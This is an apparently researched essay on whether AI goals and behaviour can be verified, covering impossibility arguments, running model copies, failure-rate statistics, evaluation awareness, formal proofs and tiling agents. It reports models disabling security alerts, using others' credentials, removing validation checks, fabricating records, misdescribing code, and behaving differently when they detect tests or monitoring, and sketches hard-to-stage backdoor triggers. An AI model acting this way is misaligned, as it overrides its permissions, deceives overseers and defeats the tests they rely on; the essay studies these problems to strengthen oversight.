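*Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão, Zenil and colleagues, 2025) draws a much stronger conclusion, that misalignment is mathematically inevitable. The paper holds that any AI with general intelligence must be universal. By Gödel's incompleteness theorems, a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove. The paper argues that a universal AI will meet such statements, fall back on rules of thumb or outside data, and so behave unpredictably. It also argues that any added constraints would form a larger system with the same problem, so no finite series of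 controls could guarantee alignment.

Gödel's theorems show only that some truths are unprovable, and the ones that matter for safety may not be among them. For example, a bank's limit on a travel agent's card still holds even if the agent is computationally universal and spends all day on arithmetic questions it can't settle. A real computer also has finite memory, so strictly speaking it isn't universal. In principle, you could answer any question about its future by running it until a state repeats. The practical obstacle is that this could take far longer than anyone has.

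The same paper offers a second proof, based on the halting problem. It describes an agent that simulates a program and settles on a constant output only if the program stops. A method for telling whether any given agent will settle on a constant output would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such method exists. The paper then extends this result to "any LLM AI agent", which doesn't follow, because a problem can be undecidable in general and still easy for particular agents, such as a model that answers every question with "no".

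Other writers draw more limited conclusions from the same kind of mathematics. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) accepts that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, and recommends building systems with guarantees from the start. The less optimistic *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) grants that restricted systems or properties may be easier to verify, but holds that the hardness results make a general procedure for open-ended use unlikely.

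Zenil's group published a later version in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026. Its supplement, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues' *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI as a Contingent Solution*, still argues from unprovable statements to irreducible behaviour that nobody can fully control. King's College London's summary, *researchers argue for diversity over control in ai development*, says the result rules out "perfect guaranteed alignment". This claim is weaker than inevitable misalignment, since an AI could be aligned without anyone being able to guarantee it.

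The group's remedy is a diverse population of AI systems that keep one another in check. The 2025 paper argues that the chance of every agent becoming harmful at once falls exponentially as the number of agents grows. If ten agents each had an independent 10 per cent chance of becoming harmful, the chance that all of them would is one in ten billion. But the chance that at least one would is about 65 per cent, and the others would have to be able to stop it. It is also doubtful that the agents would be independent, since the paper suggests that similarities between current models may come from shared biases in their training data.

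This remedy also depends on predicting the overall behavior of a population of irreducible systems. The group's own experiments gave some evidence that summary measures of behavior can be stable. A human provocateur argued against human interests in debates with commercial models such as ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5. The models' tone stayed strongly positive, with most comments scoring between 0.9 and 1.0 on a scale from −1 to 1. Their positions also shifted little from one comment to the next, although steady, polite answers in a debate are weak evidence of what a model would do.

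### Goals as summaries

A goal resembles a coarse-grained summary of an agent's behavior. "It books the cheapest flight" replaces a large table of bookings with a short description, and a manager can use it to predict what she will pay without knowing which airline the agent will choose.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's test also suggests a way to check such a summary. If two situations match in everything the summary tracks, their results must match in those respects too. Suppose the manager tracks fares and ignores commissions. If the agent always pays the lowest fare, her summary passes. If two days have identical fares but the agent pays more on the day an expensive airline offers a commission, the summary fails, and she learns that commissions matter.

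Finding the right summary for a large neural network would be much harder. A block of four cells has 65,534 possible two-symbol summaries, excluding the two that give every block the same symbol, and a block of five has more than four billion. A network has vastly more states than either block, and people have to guess which features of its situation to keep. Israeli and Goldenfeld could check every case within a block, but a manager can test her summary only on the situations she thinks to try.

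Even a correct summary may leave out what matters. The summary of Rule 146 ignores every structure narrower than three cells, and a summary of the travel agent that covers only price wouldn't reveal that it also sends staff calendars to an airline. Some systems may not have a simple summary at all. A trained network might pursue one stable goal, different goals in different circumstances, or nothing that a short description could capture.

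## Running a model instead of predicting it

Someone who holds a model's weights can find out what it will do with a particular input by running it on that input, if she has a computer as powerful as the one it normally runs on. This works even if the process is irreducible, meaning that no shortcut can predict the result, and she needs no skill at the task. The manager could save this morning's calendar and fares, give them to a copy of the travel agent that can't pay for anything, and see which flight it picks before the real agent books one.

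Most language models pick each word partly at random, using probabilities that the network computes. To reproduce a run exactly, the overseer needs the same random numbers. Without them, she can run the model many times and count how often each behavior occurs. Rounding also differs slightly between computers, which occasionally changes which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. She also needs the weights, because a customer who reaches the model over the internet can send it inputs but can't look inside it or be sure that the company won't change it between runs.

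Running a model doesn't explain why it acts as it does. If an 11th-century reader had the blueprint for an air conditioner and a machine that could build it, he could feel the cold air, but he still wouldn't know what would happen when the refrigerant leaked. To verify a property of the whole system by running it, an overseer has to generalize from the cases she has run to all the cases she hasn't.

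### What a copy makes possible

An overseer who holds the weights can still do things with a model that nobody can do with a human employee. She can run a thousand copies at once. She can run the agent through the same morning many times, changing only the commission one airline pays, so that any consistent change in the bookings must come from the commission. She can also save the model's state halfway through a task and return to it as often as she likes, and the model won't remember the earlier attempts. Some proof protocols also use this ability to return to a saved state.

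In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used it at the UK AI Security Institute to test whether four models would sabotage safety research. A second model, the evaluator, played the users and made up the replies of the computer the tested model was working on. If the tested model refused the task or said this looked like a test, the evaluator could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.

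If the evaluator goes back and tries again until the tested model stops mentioning tests, the last version of the conversation will make the scenario look more convincing than it was. Souly and colleagues therefore measured what happened in the last version, in any version, and on average across all of them.

An overseer can also read a network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) and alter them to see how the output changes. Audits for hidden objectives rely partly on these methods.

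### Choosing inputs and counting failures

Running a copy of a model shows how it behaves on a particular input, but the overseer has to think of the input. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that an agent inside OpenAI switched off security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications too. A test with that instruction might have revealed the problem beforehand, but someone would have had to realize that an instruction about chat messages could affect security alerts.

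One remedy is to search for failures. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial audits alongside fixed tests and monitoring. Infobae reports that in these audits, other AI agents get a lot of computing power to look for failures. The audits found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed validation checks that were in the way, and fabricated records without telling the user. Such a search can find rare failures, but it doesn't show how often they occur in ordinary use, because the auditors deliberately look for them.

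To estimate how often failures occur, the overseer can draw her tests at random from the requests the model will get in use. She then doesn't have to guess which inputs matter. Suppose the model fails each test with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it passes all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5 per cent of the time satisfies

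(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × −ln(1 − *p*) = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. For small *p*, −ln(1 − *p*) is close to *p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who hadn't yet had a disaster with a particular operation. It gave 3/*n* as the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval when there are more than 30 patients.

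After 10,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.03 per cent, or 300 failures in a million uses. Bland points out in *Detecting a single event* that the best estimate after a clean record is still zero, but that not having seen an event doesn't mean you never will. To bring the limit down to one failure in a million uses, the overseer would need about three million clean runs. Whether 300 failures are acceptable depends on the kind of failure. A company can tolerate 300 badly chosen flights more easily than 300 leaked calendars.

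The calculation doesn't require knowing how the model works or how capable it is, so a weak overseer can use it on a much stronger system. But O'Reilly's *Case Summary* states that the events must be independent and their probability constant. Running ten prompts a thousand times each gives 10,000 runs but little information about an eleventh prompt. The failure rate in use may also differ from the rate in tests, because users ask for different things or because someone is deliberately trying to make the model fail. The limit calculated from the tests then doesn't apply to the failure rate in use.

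### Judging actions and reproducing the world

The overseer also has to recognise a failure when she sees one. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a tester who writes as peralice describes skimming through runs in which an automated grader had marked Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 as cheating. Fable's explanations were so plausible that the grader seemed to have a bug. A closer look showed that the model had described its solutions using slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the differences mattered.

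Here the tester could settle the question by comparing two sets of numbers. But if the output were a new drug design, the overseer could read every line and still not know what the drug would do to a patient. Missed failures also weaken the statistics. If reviewers notice only a fraction *s* of failures, each run has an *s* × *p* chance of a visible failure, so a clean record over *n* runs limits *p* to 3/(*sn*). After 10,000 clean runs, reviewers who catch half of the failures can rule out only rates above 600 in a million.

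A long deployment is harder to reproduce, because copying the model doesn't copy the world it acts in. Over a year, the travel agent will get emails from colleagues and see fares change, sometimes because of what it has booked. The manager could replay last year's records to a new version of the agent. But once the new version books a different flight, the records don't show what the airline would have replied, so somebody has to make up a reply. Infobae reports that OpenAI sees this problem even in simulations based on real conversations. If the simulated replies from tools are inconsistent, the model may detect this and behave differently.

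A small chance of failure per action can also add up over a long task. If an agent has a 0.03 per cent chance of going wrong at each step, independently of the other steps, it has about a 26 per cent chance of going wrong at least once in 1,000 steps. And some failures don't show up in any single step. In a post on the safety of long-running models, OpenAI writes that overseers must ask what outcome a sequence of actions is working towards, as well as whether each action is allowed. After a series of incidents, the company paused internal use of a new model and then built tests from those incidents. It found that improving the model's results on the tests led to safer behaviour in use, though it could build them only after the failures had happened.

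Imperfect simulations can still help compare models. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Errors in the simulation may affect both models similarly, which would make the comparison more reliable than either figure alone.

### Models that recognise tests

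A model may behave differently in tests than in real use if it can tell them apart, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it takes a situation to be real, and it mistakes one test in ten for real use. Ten thousand clean tests then provide only as much evidence as 1,000 tests that the model takes to be real, and the upper limit on failures in real use rises from 300 to 3,000 in a million. If the model recognises every test, the clean results give no limit.

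Souly and colleagues tried to make their tests hard to recognise by studying the tools and messages of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and building a close imitation of it. They then showed three Claude models pairs of transcripts, one from real use at the institute and one in which the imitation had handled a similar everyday task, and asked which was the test. Two of the models did worse than chance, and the third was right 62 per cent of the time. All three did much better on the sabotage scenarios, often because those involved more sensitive, high-stakes work than the real transcripts.

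A realistic environment may not be enough if the task itself looks like a test. Souly and colleagues think this may be unavoidable, because companies probably don't yet use models for many of the tasks where sabotage would be most dangerous.

They also counted how often the models brought up the possibility of a test without a prompt:

| Model | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
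|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, pre-release version | 12.7% | 17.1% |

GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the institute couldn't see its reasoning. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models, although the two in the table often refused to help with research they objected to. The researchers acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is very confident it won't be caught, or only after some trigger they hadn't tried.

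Newer models seem to recognise tests more easily. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from. Answers were scored by AUROC, the probability that a model will rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1; the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in all three families of closed models (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones in a few months.

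These scores partly reflect writing style. Li and colleagues found that every model they checked rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, whoever the user was. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in scores. They also asked the models directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider whether it is being tested while it is working.

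An overseer can't settle whether a model has noticed a test just by reading what it writes. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open-weight models. They took 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator, and averaged the differences in its activations. They then used this average to classify new prompts as real conversations or test questions. At the best layer of each model, the AUROC was above 0.7. But at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign of awareness, and the activation results for a prompt were almost unrelated to what the model wrote. Activations therefore give an overseer evidence that the text doesn't, although an AUROC of 0.7 still means many mistakes.

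Noticing a test matters only if it changes what the model does. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied this in September 2025 in their work on anti-scheming training, which aims to stop models from secretly working against their instructions. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that explicit reasoning about being in a test could reduce the models' covert actions, and that removing this reasoning could increase them. At least some of the good behaviour in those tests therefore depended on the model noticing the test.

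Peralice gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the same line, the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and real tests aren't usually labelled so plainly.

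A team led by Manodeep Ray and Vivek Srivastava told ten models either that someone might monitor their answers or that nobody would. The models then chose between following a rule and acting on a value such as sympathy. Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that the models followed the rule more often when told about monitoring, by an average of about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. The researchers worded the rule differently for each of the 32 values, so they couldn't fully separate the effect of a value from the effect of the wording.

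But awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In November 2026, OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations in real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae. The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real cases. Their success depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the task, perhaps because they treated a genuine warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests with real cases only roughly.

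An overseer therefore can't correct for test awareness by assuming that real behaviour is worse than test behaviour by a fixed amount, since even the direction of the error can vary. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because its output mentioned being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable.

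### Events that testers can't stage

Even a tester with a perfect imitation of the real world would be unable to find some of the inputs that make a model misbehave. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains two large prime numbers whose product is a particular 617-digit number. The model can check this with one multiplication. To trigger the bad behaviour, the tester would have to find the two primes, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that for a well-chosen number of that size. She could run the model for years without seeing a failure, while somebody who knew the primes could cause one immediately.

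A malicious developer could build such a trigger on purpose. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce one so exact, but a model could respond to a real event that is merely hard to fake. For example, a tester can easily tell a model that its developer has gone bankrupt, but convincing the model is much harder if it can read dozens of news sites, look up court records and write to former employees.

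If the overseer has access to the weights and can find the part of the network that checks for the event, she can also set its activations as though the event had happened, without producing the primes or faking the news. But she has to know what to look for, or at least be able to spot an unusual check among billions of weights.

### Showing a model its own forecast

Even when running a copy correctly shows what a model would do, the prediction can turn out wrong if the model sees it before acting. Suppose the travel agent has to choose between flight A and flight B, and is built to do the opposite of any prediction it sees. The manager runs a copy without showing it a prediction, and the copy chooses A. If she then tells the real agent that it will choose A, it chooses B, and if she tells it that it will choose B, it chooses A.

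This happens because the announcement is part of the agent's input, and the copy ran without it. If *f*(*x*) is the flight the agent chooses after hearing the prediction *x*, the prediction is correct only when *f*(*x*) = *x*. For the contrary agent, *f*(A) = B and *f*(B) = A, so no announcement is correct. The manager can still predict its choice perfectly. She can decide what to announce, run a copy that hears the same announcement, and seal the result in an envelope that the agent can't see inside before it chooses.

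If an agent only wants the cheapest flight, the manager can safely tell it the right answer. She could also test an agent by giving copies of it different predictions for the same morning. If their bookings differ, the agent is responding to something besides fares.

Announcing a probability sometimes helps. Suppose the agent hears that it will choose A with probability *p*, and then chooses A with probability 1 − *p*. An announcement of 50 per cent is then correct. If the agent's probability of choosing A changes continuously with the announced probability, at least one announcement is correct, because a graph of the first against the second must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal. But if the agent always chooses A when the announced probability is below 50 per cent and always chooses B otherwise, its probability of choosing A jumps from 1 to 0, and no announcement is correct.

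The agent might also try to work out the prediction by running its own weights. If it runs an exact copy of itself on the same input, the copy will start by running another copy, and so on, and none of them will ever choose a flight. The same happens if an overseer simulates an agent that is simulating the overseer. One of them has to stop early and guess, and equal computing power doesn't determine which.

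## Does unpredictable action imply unverifiable goals?

An overseer who runs copies of a model learns about its goals only in the situations she tries. Some writers think she can't learn more than this about a system more capable than she is, because she can't predict what it will do. Roman Yampolskiy, for example, said on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that if you can't predict what a system is capable of, "you can't really verify that it's going to be safe".

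Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, proposed that the more capable an entity is, the less likely people are to be able to predict, control or verify it. He quoted Gerwin Klein, a computer scientist who proves programs correct, as saying that if you build a system with truly unexpected behaviour, "by definition you cannot verify that it is safe", because you don't know what it will do. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, repeats Klein's remark but omits his reason. Haider also argues that an AI can't be certain that a more powerful successor is safe, partly because it can't fully predict the successor's actions.

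Written out in full, the inference is:

1. We can't predict what a more capable system will do.
2. To verify what a system is trying to do, we must be able to predict what it will do.
3. So we can't verify what a more capable system is trying to do.

The second premise usually goes unstated. "What it will do" could mean the system's exact actions, or only whether those actions will stay within certain limits. The copying argument supports the first premise only for exact actions. But the second premise is false for exact actions, because the manager doesn't need to know what her travel agent will buy to be sure that it won't spend more than its card allows. The second premise is more plausible for limits, but nobody has shown that the first premise is true for them.

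Klein seems to have meant something narrower than the inference needs. In the same interview, with the research institute MIRI, he said that systems that do their own reasoning "could still be made safe" if people can show that the reasoning is sound and explore what it implies in the situations they expect. His remark about "truly unexpected" behaviour makes most sense if it refers to systems whose behaviour nobody can put any limits on, which would exclude a chess program that plays surprising but legal moves.

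Yampolskiy's 2016 paper relies mainly on a different argument, that every verifier needs another verifier to check it. The 2021 survey *Impossibility Results in AI* lists unpredictability and unverifiability separately and cites different work for each.

### What Deep Blue's programmers knew

The standard reply to this inference is that Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its moves but knew it would try to win. According to Arbital, they could work this out from how it searched through possible games. Yampolskiy accepts this in *Unpredictability of AI*, and states his own result as nobody being able to consistently predict a smarter system's actions "even if we know terminal goals of the system". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the problem in nearly the same way. If actions can be unpredictable when the goals are known, their unpredictability can't show that the goals are unknowable.

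The programmers could know the goal of a chess program of this type from the rule it uses to choose moves. The program scores positions, looks several moves ahead, allows for the opponent's best replies, and picks the move with the best guaranteed score. Suppose move A could lead to a position scored +5 or −3, depending on the reply, and move B to +1 or 0. The program plays B, because B's worst result is 0 and A's is −3. A programmer can understand this rule without knowing which positions will come up in tomorrow's game. If the code gives a win the highest possible score and a loss the lowest, she knows that the program steers towards winning. If somebody had reversed the scores by mistake, it would steer towards losing, and she could find that in the code too.

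The programmer knows this goal because people wrote the rule that chooses the actions. But Deep Blue usually couldn't search to the end of the game, so it used a scoring formula, called an evaluation function, to estimate how good a position was. If the formula had valued pawns too highly, the program would have grabbed pawns and lost games. The programmer can learn what the program maximises by reading the code, but she has to look at its results to find out whether maximising that wins games.

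With a trained network, nobody wrote a rule that a verifier could read. The Go program AlphaGo is partly written and partly trained, since engineers wrote its search procedure but trained the networks that judge positions. The engineers know that the search favours moves the networks rate highly, but they can't read off why the networks rate those moves highly. A language model that only produces one word after another doesn't even have a written search procedure.

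Yampolskiy writes that the developers of a generally intelligent AI would be "in exactly the same situation" as Deep Blue's developers, because they may know its ultimate goals without knowing its plan. That is too optimistic for a trained system, whose developers know what they rewarded in training but have to infer what the system ended up pursuing. Deep Blue is therefore a counterexample to the claim that unpredictable action implies unverifiable goals, but it doesn't show that anyone can verify a learned goal.

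### Does knowing a goal require prediction?

In *Pessimism about AI Safety*, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they think the standard reply begs the question. They agree that safety doesn't require predicting every output, but they say people must predict whether a system will bring about acceptable outcomes, such as ones in which humanity survives. They argue that knowing the system's goals can't replace this prediction, because knowing the goals would require making it. They consider three views of what a goal is.

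The essay considers three views of what a goal is. On the first, a goal is a pattern in behaviour. Rabbits want carrots in the sense that they tend to eat them, so to know that an AI doesn't want to hurt people, you would already have to know that it tends not to hurt them. On the second view, a system learns its goal in training. The essay's example is a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. Once people release it and give it red paint, it might start painting the ground red, because it learned to prefer red ground. According to the essay, you could discover this preference only by predicting what the robot will do. On the third view, engineers build the goal in. The essay grants that a known built-in goal would solve the prediction problem, but calls such goals "a technological fantasy" for the kinds of systems likely to become generally intelligent.

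The argument about patterns is mistaken because being able to predict some of an agent's actions follows from knowing its goal and isn't required for learning that goal. If you look into a bag and see only red balls, you can predict that the next ball drawn will be red, but you didn't need to predict the draw to see what was in the bag. Similarly, if an engineer proves from a program's code that it never deletes a file, she can use the proof to predict that it won't delete one tomorrow.

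Knowing an agent's goal also isn't enough to predict the outcome. You can know that a beginner wants to win at chess and still expect her to lose. An AI with good intentions could do harm by mistake, so people might need to predict outcomes even after verifying its goals.

The essay's argument is strongest for learned goals, because neither the training nor the code reveals them. But the robot's owners can investigate its goals without predicting what it will do with paint. They can put a copy in a closed room with a tin of red paint and watch, or look for differences inside the network, though neither method is certain to work.

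Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also offer a more general argument against predicting whether a highly intelligent system is safe:

1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If a method could predict with certainty that such a system is safe, the system could use the method to predict the results of its own deliberation.
3. So no such method exists.

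The first premise is plausible if "results" means the exact decision. Someone choosing between pasta and ratatouille may have to think before she knows which she'll have. But a safety check only has to establish some property of the decision, such as that it won't harm anyone, and people often know that much beforehand. The person choosing dinner knows she won't decide to poison her guests. The travel agent could determine before comparing any fares that it will choose a flight under 500 euros, because its code first discards the others. The argument therefore has the same ambiguity as the original inference.

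The essay concedes that the argument covers only predictions made with certainty, since people regularly predict their own choices with high confidence. For less certain predictions, it uses the good regulator theorem, which it interprets to mean that a controller must have the same structure as the system it controls. An AI's controller would then be about as complex as the AI, and about as hard to trust. Yet a bank that declines payments over 500 euros controls how much the travel agent spends by checking only the size of each payment.

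### Proof without prediction

A sorting program is a simple case of verification without prediction. It takes a list, for example of names, and returns it in alphabetical order. One method, insertion sort, takes the names one at a time and builds a new list. It puts each name just before the first name in the new list that comes later in the alphabet, or at the end if there isn't one. You can prove that this works for every list:

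1. After the first name, the new list has only one name, so it is in order.
2. Suppose the new list is in order after *k* names. The next name goes in front of all the later names and behind all the others, so the list is still in order.
3. By repeating step 2, you can see that the list is in order after any number of names.

Sixty different names can arrive in about 8 × 10⁸¹ different orders. The proof covers all of them and every longer list, and the person who wrote it didn't have to predict a single output. She can't tell which of a million names will end up in 500,000th place without going through the list.

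She does have to prove the right claim. A program that always returns an empty list also never returns a list that is out of order. So the specification must also require every name to appear as often in the new list as in the old one. Insertion sort meets this condition too, because it adds each name once and removes none.

Klein's own work is a better example than sorting, which has only one correct answer, so the specification already determines the output. According to MIRI, he led the project that in 2009 produced the first machine-checked proof that a general-purpose microkernel does what its specification requires. A microkernel is a very small core of an operating system, which controls what other programs can do with the computer's memory and hardware. This one, called seL4, has about 10,000 lines of code. Klein's group later proved that it also protects data integrity, meaning that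 programs can't change data without permission.

That proof doesn't depend on which programs people run on seL4. Someone could run a chess program whose moves nobody can predict, and the proof would still establish that it can't overwrite another program's memory without permission. The proof is about what programs can do and doesn't establish their goals. But it shows that people can establish a claim about everything a system will do without predicting any particular thing it does.

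### Prediction without knowing the goal

You can also predict an agent's actions without knowing its goals. Suppose an agent has gone through 1,000 rooms, each with a prize behind a blue door and nothing behind a red one, and has opened the blue door every time. If the next room is the same, you can confidently predict that the agent will open the blue door, but you don't know whether it wants prizes or just likes blue.

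More rooms of the same kind won't help. If you start out thinking the two goals are equally likely, the odds will still be 1 to 1 after a million rooms, because both goals imply that the agent will open the blue door. A single room with the prize behind the red door would distinguish the two goals, provided the agent can tell where the prize is.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this kind of problem into a theorem. Two hypotheses about a model, θ and θ′, are behaviourally equivalent under a set of tests if

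*P*θ(*D*) = *P*θ′(*D*)

for every set of results *D* that the tests could produce. In other words, both hypotheses make every possible result equally likely. In the 1,000 rooms, wanting prizes and liking blue are equivalent in this sense. The theorem concerns models that can pick up signs of being tested. Under certain assumptions, it establishes that a finite set of behavioural tests can't single out such a model's goal, and can only narrow it down to a class of policies that all pass.

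Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt openly indicated an evaluation and to behave differently when the same intent was only implied. Because the training was designed to have this effect, the result shows that such models can exist, but not how often ordinary training produces them. The problem does not depend on unpredictability, since an evaluator could correctly predict every answer in her tests and still not know what the model would do outside them.

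### Ambiguity that does no harm

Some uncertainty about an agent's goal would remain even if you knew what it does on every possible input. An agent that counts each prize as one point makes the same choices as an agent that counts each prize as two. In general, if *U* is the score an agent gives to outcomes, *a* is a positive number and *b* is any number, then

E[*aU* + *b*] = *a*E[*U*] + *b*,

where E is the expected value. Whichever action has the highest expected *U* also has the highest expected *aU* + *b*, so no experiment could tell the two scores apart.

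Yampolskiy (2020) reports in *On Controllability of AI* that Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability. They use the term experimental unidentifiability for cases like the blue doors, where the observed behaviour fits two different goals. If you only want to know what the agent will do, representational ambiguity is harmless because both descriptions always lead to the same prediction, but experimental ambiguity can be dangerous because the two goals may lead to very different actions in a situation you haven't seen.

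Complete knowledge of behaviour also doesn't tell you how good an agent is at getting what it wants. Someone who loses every game of chess might be trying to win and doing it badly, or trying to lose and doing it well. Yampolskiy cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone can't separate an agent's goal from its way of pursuing it, even if you prefer simple explanations. This doesn't matter if you only want to predict the player's next game. It matters if you hire a grandmaster to play on the player's behalf, because you have to tell the grandmaster whether to win or lose. Similarly, ambiguity about an AI system's goal that is harmless today could become harmful if its developers change its behaviour by retraining it or making it more capable.

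### When unpredictability does get in the way

There are two main ways to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. One is to compare its actions with what an agent with the right goal would do, which requires predicting that other agent. The other is to look at the consequences of its actions. Arbital notes that if a short description covers the consequences of an agent's past actions, you might guess that those consequences are its goal and expect more of them, even if you can't predict its next action. Someone who saw Deep Blue win many games could guess that it was trying to win without understanding any of its moves.

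If a verifier can't predict an agent's actions, she can't check its goal by comparing what it does with what she expected. This is a serious problem if the agent learned its goal and she has only its behaviour to go on, but can't judge the consequences of that behaviour. She can't tell whether a strange action is a brilliant way to reach the right goal or a step towards a different one.

An example from The Great Simplification shows how much verification depends on judging consequences. Yampolskiy compares a program that schedules flights with a system that does new physics. You can test the first by checking, for example, that a flight doesn't leave after the traveller needs to arrive. But he asks how anyone could guarantee that nothing the second invents will be harmful. He presents this as a problem of prediction. The manager usually can't predict her travel agent's bookings either, but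 she can check them because she knows what a good itinerary looks like. Given the complete design of a machine based on new physics, she might be no more able to judge what it would do than the 11th-century reader of the air-conditioner blueprint.

### Routes that remain open

One way to verify a system without predicting it is to design it so that the important property is easy to check. Klein gave MIRI the example of a device with a log file that other programs must never change. Engineers can put a small filter between those programs and the file system to refuse every request to write to the log. They then have to verify only that the filter works and that nothing can get around it, instead of checking every program. Similarly, an aircraft could have a complex controller for normal flight and a much simpler one that takes over and lands it if something goes wrong.

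These designs limit the damage a bad goal can do, but they don't reveal the goal. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, recommends not deploying powerful networks directly. If a network discovered a better way to steer a rocket, people would have it write the method as ordinary code and verify the code. The network's goal would then matter less, but this works only for skills that someone can write as a program and specify precisely.

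People could also try to prove something about the AI system itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes combining a model of the world, a mathematical specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a certificate people can audit. The certificate would establish that the system meets the specification if the model of the world is right. But according to the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, even a small network with a few billion parameters is far too large for current verification tools. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* notes that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, or as hard as any problem in NP. This difficulty is a better reason for pessimism than unpredictability, but it concerns the worst case, and a network designed to be easy to verify might avoid it. Even a successful proof shows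 only that a program meets its specification, and *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* warns that it gives no assurance that the specification fits the world.

Researchers could also look inside the network. If they found the activations that represent where the prize is, they could change them to the pattern the agent has when the prize is behind the red door. If the agent then opened the red door, that would be evidence that it wants prizes. Santos-Grueiro concludes that getting past the limits of behavioural tests requires information beyond inputs and outputs. Yampolskiy is doubtful. He told The Great Simplification that a researcher might find a part of a network that responds to faces but would learn little about the network as a whole. But a small part may be enough to answer a narrow question, such as whether the agent uses the location of the prize.

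The system could also help the overseer verify it. Yampolskiy himself wrote that each generation of a self-improving system should ideally produce a proof of its safety that outsiders can check. The overseer wouldn't have to predict the system's actions or find the proof herself, just as a club chess player can follow a winning queen sacrifice that she would never have thought of. But a system with bad goals might offer a false proof, so this helps only if the overseer can find the error without trusting the system.

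## Trusting a stronger successor by proof

An AI system may also have to approve a system more capable than itself, for example when it rewrites its own code or builds a better version of itself. It then has to judge whether the new version will pursue the same goal, though by Vinge's principle it usually can't predict that version's exact actions. Vingean reflection is reasoning about a more capable agent under that restriction. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that the original agent has all the power in one sense, because it decides which successor to build, while the successor has all the power in another, because it is much more intelligent.

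In Arbital's logical version of the restriction, the successor's actions may appear only inside quantifiers, which are phrases such as "for every". For example, the original agent may rely on the claim that every flight its successor books will arrive on time, but not on a list of the flights.

The weaker agent could also test its successor, but Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that even extensive testing isn't enough when mistakes could be catastrophic. They describe an experiment in which a program evolved circuit designs to produce an oscillating signal. One design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced this design. They therefore want a formal explanation of why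 a system should behave well in situations its designers never imagined.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff proposed a model of this problem in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Fallenstein and Soares later developed it. An agent tiles if it approves successors like itself, which approve successors like themselves, and so on, like identical tiles covering a floor. In LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, trust means being able to prove that a successor's conclusions will be true.

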